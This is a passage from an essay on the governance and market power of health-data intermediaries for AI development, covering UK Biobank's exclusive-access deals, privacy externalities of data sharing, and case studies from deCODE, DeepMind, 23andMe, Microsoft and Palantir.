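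UK Biobank charges for access, but around 800 student projects have paid a reduced fee, and almost 800 early-career researchers and researchers in poorer countries have had help with the fee or with computing costs. Eden Tekle, a biomedical engineer at Jimma University in Ethiopia, is using the data to develop AI that looks for kidney disease in photographs of the retina. Applications from less wealthy countries rose 3.5-fold after researchers there got free data and computing, according to UK Biobank's *2024 report and financial statements* (2024), though the initial number may have been small.

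These figures show that the pool is open, but not who gains most from it. They count people and projects without separating companies from universities, and one drug company's project could be worth more than a thousand student dissertations combined. Large companies also provide some of the help for small users. Industry sponsors pay for the fund that covers fees, and Amazon Web Services supports the computing credits.

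A data body can be open and still exclude some users. In January 2025, after consulting its participant and ethics advisers, UK Biobank decided to stop approving applications from insurance companies. It had previously treated insurers like other researchers, and 31 participants withdrew when newspapers reported this, according to its Oversight Committee. Excluding insurers has a fairly clear benefit, since they are the companies best placed to use health data against the people it describes.

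### Early access for drug companies

The paper on Covid-19 research describes UK Biobank's data as available to all genuine researchers "with no preferential or exclusive access". This holds for most of the data, but companies that pay for new measurements use the results first. Four companies that helped fund the sequencing of all 500,000 participants' genomes could use the analysis platform from late 2020, while other researchers had to wait until September 2021.

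Access to data on blood proteins followed the same pattern. The first study covered about 53,000 participants, and UK Biobank's project record lists nine to fifteen months for the work and a further nine months of exclusivity. UK Biobank then announced a study of 300,000 samples, and the 14 companies paying for it again got nine months of exclusive access. They include Pfizer, GSK and Novo Nordisk, as well as Isomorphic Labs and Calico, both owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. UK Biobank named developing AI models as one of the data's main uses.

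This looks like a reasonable exchange. The companies have to return their results, and everyone else gets data that public funders had not paid for. Other scientists have cited a paper from the first study more than 400 times. Nine months is short compared with the decade it takes to develop a drug, and 14 rivals get the data at once, so none of them can keep it to itself. But nine months is long enough to file patents on the most obvious discoveries, and if companies pay for each new kind of measurement, they will always get the newest data first.

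The terms of a newer project are vaguer. In October 2026 IMU Biosciences, a company that studies the immune system, announced that it would analyse 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples with other firms. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reported that a British government programme was helping to fund the work on the grounds that single companies may struggle to build such resources. The data will go back to UK Biobank "over time", according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026), which mentions no deadline. Public funders are well placed to require a deadline.

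### The power of the body in the middle

A developer can do without any single hospital's X-rays, so a hospital that negotiates alone gets a poor price. If 200 hospitals negotiate through one body, the developer has no other supplier. This is the usual argument for data trusts and cooperatives, but a body with that much power could also favour a partner, refuse its critics or charge more than a small company can pay.

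An intermediary may also earn more by restricting access. Suppose ten developers would each pay €1 million for data that the others can also use, and one would pay €12 million for exclusive access. The exclusive deal brings in €2 million more, even though ten licences cost little more to provide than one and patients would benefit from ten competing products. Sellers do face this choice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most AI data licences are non-exclusive but that buyers pay a premium for exclusivity.

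Voluntary bodies have seldom had enough power to abuse, because hospitals, banks and platforms kept their own copies of the data. National hubs can have more power. In July 2026 the British government launched its Health Data Research Service, which BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) describes as covering NHS data nationwide. A single application process should help small companies most, since they can least afford lawyers for a dozen separate applications. But a developer that the service turns down may have no other way to get the data.

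Choksi and colleagues cite concerns from research in South Africa that data trusts would reinforce existing differences in power. Data protection authorities there lack resources, and communities often rely on customary processes. The people with the time and standing to become trustees are probably those who already have influence.

#### Costs for people who never joined

Jones and Tonetti worry that firms share too little data. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that people give up too much of it and are paid too little for it, because each person's data also reveals something about others.

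Suppose a platform wants to know one fact about each of two people, and values full knowledge of either fact at 1. Anna values her privacy at 0.5, so she will sell. Ben values his at 2, so on his own he would refuse. But the two facts have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for identical twins. Once Anna has sold, the platform can account for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in Ben's fact. Refusing would now protect only the other 19%, so he will sell for 0.19 × 2, or 0.38. His sale exposes 81% of Anna's fact in the same way, so she will accept 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.10.

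The platform pays about 0.48 for information it values at 2, and Anna and Ben lose privacy they value at 2.5. The trade leaves the three worse off by 0.5 in total, although each acted sensibly. In Acemoglu and colleagues' version, the correlation is close to 1 and both prices fall almost to zero. They conclude that a low price for data does not show that people care little about privacy. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

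When members of a cooperative vote to sell their genomes, they also sell a good deal of information about their siblings and cousins, who have no vote. One member, one vote is a fair way to divide the proceeds, but it doesn't protect relatives who didn't join.

The two theories conflict less than they seem to because they address different situations. Jones and Tonetti mainly consider data that a firm already holds and could share with other firms, while Acemoglu and colleagues consider the point at which a person hands data over. Hospital records exist whether or not anyone pools them, so the case for wider sharing is stronger for them. The worry about too much sharing is more relevant to a company that persuades people to send in their DNA.

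Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a trusted third party transform each person's data before it reaches the platform, removing whatever it reveals about others. De-identification, by contrast, hides the person who shared the data. The proposed scheme would suit a platform that wants information about individuals, but it would suit AI training much less well, since what a medical model learns from one patient is mostly what holds for similar patients.

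### Iceland, the Royal Free and 23andMe

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that authorised a national database of medical records and put it under the control of a single company. deCODE genetics received the exclusive licence in January 2000, for twelve years. The company, which the neurologist Kári Stefánsson had founded in 1996, already had a research deal with the drug company Roche worth up to $200 million. The law presumed that patients consented unless they opted out, and about 20,000 of some 280,000 Icelanders did so. Many doctors objected to handing over records.

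In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled for a woman who did not want her dead father's records in the database, because people could infer things about her from his hereditary traits. Acemoglu and colleagues later modelled the same problem. The court also found that the law did not protect privacy well enough. deCODE never built the database.

Even without the monopoly, the company recruited consenting volunteers, eventually more than half of Iceland's adults, and made many discoveries about genes and disease. But it filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the American drug company Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research but had no vote on who would own the company.

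Control can also shift through an ordinary contract. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began sending DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned doctors of sudden kidney damage. The ICO ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients about this use of their records, but did not fine it. Streams applied a fixed formula from the NHS, and DeepMind denied training AI on the data, although Jia and colleagues describe the records as used in "deep learning products".

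The case better illustrates how hospitals can become dependent on one company. DeepMind charged little or nothing for the app, so the hospitals had little reason to look for competitors. In 2018 outside reviewers appointed by DeepMind warned that its contracts could give it excessive monopoly power, because other companies' apps might have to reach the hospitals' data through its system. DeepMind had also promised to keep patients' data separate from Google. Later that year Google announced that it was absorbing the Streams team, and the hospitals had to agree new contracts with Google. Google decided to shut the app down in 2021.

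The American company 23andMe sold DNA tests to about 15 million people, and most of them agreed to let it use their data for research. In 2018 GSK invested $300 million in the company and became its exclusive partner in drug discovery for five years. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' data was its most valuable asset. The drug company Regeneron won an auction with a bid of $256 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, then offered $305 million through a non-profit she had set up, and a judge approved that sale in June.

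The price was about $20 per customer, including the rest of the business. More than two dozen states had sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without customers' express consent. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let people delete their data, and about 1.9 million had requested deletion by June. Deletion removes a customer's own record but not those of relatives who also took the test.

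A non-profit owner was probably better for customers, but they got one because Wojcicki had the money to outbid a drug company. 23andMe's privacy policy had allowed it to transfer data in a bankruptcy. A trust or a charity would have given customers more protection, because trustees must use its assets for its stated purpose even when it closes.

### The companies that run the platforms

Moving researchers from downloading data to working on a secure platform puts the platform's supplier in a strong position. UK Biobank's platform is supplied by DNAnexus, an American software company, under a six-year contract, and runs on cloud computers in Britain. In 2025 and 2026 UK Biobank arranged to extend the contract by up to two years while it moved researchers onto the platform and built its output checks, and it took legal advice because of public procurement rules. The cloud provider has continued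 to donate credits for storage.

None of this is improper, and changing suppliers in the middle of the move would have been reckless. But the longer researchers write their code for one platform, the harder it becomes to leave. A single platform is also a single point of failure, as researchers found when UK Biobank closed theirs within a few hours in April.

#### Microsoft and the French hub

In 2019, France's Health Data Hub chose Microsoft's cloud through a public purchasing catalogue, without a dedicated competition. The hub argued that no French supplier could meet its needs in time. Critics objected that American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the risk existed but refused to suspend the hub. The health minister then promised to move the data to another host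 within two years.

The promised move did not happen by the deadline. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never have to pass French data to the American authorities, though he said this had not happened. The next month the French government started looking for a new host for the main database. In 2026, more than three years after the deadline, it was still arranging the move.

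The main consequence of the hub's choice of Microsoft was a long wait for its copy of the national database, because the data protection regulator was reluctant to see it on an American company's servers. As far as anyone knows, Microsoft did not misuse any records. The hub had picked the quickest option, but the dispute over it lasted longer than building a slower one probably would have taken.

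#### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir, an American data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, began working for the NHS in March 2020 on a store of Covid-19 data, for £1. By December it had a two-year contract worth £23.5 million. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build its Federated Data Platform, for up to £330 million over seven years. Hospitals use the platform for tasks such as scheduling operations and planning discharges. It is not a source of AI training data for outside developers.

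The contract makes Palantir a processor, so it may handle records only on the instructions of NHS England and the hospitals. It may not sell the data or use it to train its own models. NHS England published the contract with much of the text blacked out, so outsiders could not check all the terms. Palantir still supplied the platform in 2026, and the NHS can end the contract in 2027.

Palantir's critics mostly fear that it will look at or exploit the records. The contract deals with this risk fairly well on paper, and a breach would endanger the company's other government work. Dependence on the software is the more likely problem. Hospitals own the data and can take it elsewhere, but the screens, links and routines that staff build in Palantir's software are much harder to move. If the NHS wanted to leave in 2027, it would have to replace these in every hospital using the platform. Palantir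 won the 2023 contract against other bidders, though its three years of earlier work inside the NHS probably helped.

### Which limits have held

Open access on equal terms has the best record. UK Biobank has served thousands of small users alongside the largest drug companies. But each additional user could leak the data, and vetting is not perfect. *Leaks from the UK Biobank undermine trust*, a BMJ editorial, mentions a group promoting racist pseudoscience whose members were filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained the data. The platform that replaced downloads may be safer, but it makes users depend on one supplier and on help with computing costs.

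Limits on exclusivity are easy to write and check. The EU's Data Governance Act generally forbids public bodies to grant exclusive rights over the protected data they hold, but allows such rights for up to 12 months if a service in the public interest would otherwise be impossible. British government guidance from 2019 told NHS organisations not to sign exclusive deals for raw patient data.

| Arrangement | Who had exclusive rights | For how long |
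|---|---|---|
| Iceland's health database | deCODE | 12 years, though it never built the database |
| 23andMe's drug discovery programme | GSK | 5 years |
| UK Biobank's genome sequences | Four companies | Late 2020 to September 2021 |
| UK Biobank's larger protein study | 14 companies | 9 months |

UK Biobank is a charity outside the EU, so the Act does not apply to it, but both of its exclusive access arrangements would fit within the 12-month limit. A short, fixed period of exclusive access seems to be enough to attract companies' money. A ban on exclusive access would not have helped at the Royal Free, because DeepMind's advantage came from running the system that other companies would have had to use to reach the data.

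Rules that separate the intermediary from any business that uses the data have been tried mainly on small companies. The neutrality conditions in the Data Governance Act would forbid much of what made 23andMe valuable, but few intermediaries have had to meet them. A separation that the owner can cancel gives little protection when the data is valuable. DeepMind's separation from Google rested on a promise, and it ended with a company reorganisation.

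Federation has worked for the brain tumour and Covid-19 models, and it leaves no central body that could sell the records or go bankrupt while holding them. But it does not spread control over the software. OpenSAFELY covers so many patients partly because two companies already store the records of almost every GP practice in England. Each hospital trust has its own version of Palantir's "federated" platform and decides what to share, but Palantir supplies every version.

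India has come closest to solving this. Its account aggregators follow common technical standards, so a customer can choose among several licensed companies, and a bank that connects to the system can deal with all of them. This would be harder for a secure research platform, which has to store data and run complicated code as well as pass messages. A hub could still require its supplier to use open formats, and could pay a second supplier to run a small copy of the service to test whether the hub could leave the first. France's move away from Microsoft will give other hubs their first real figure for the cost of leaving a supplier.
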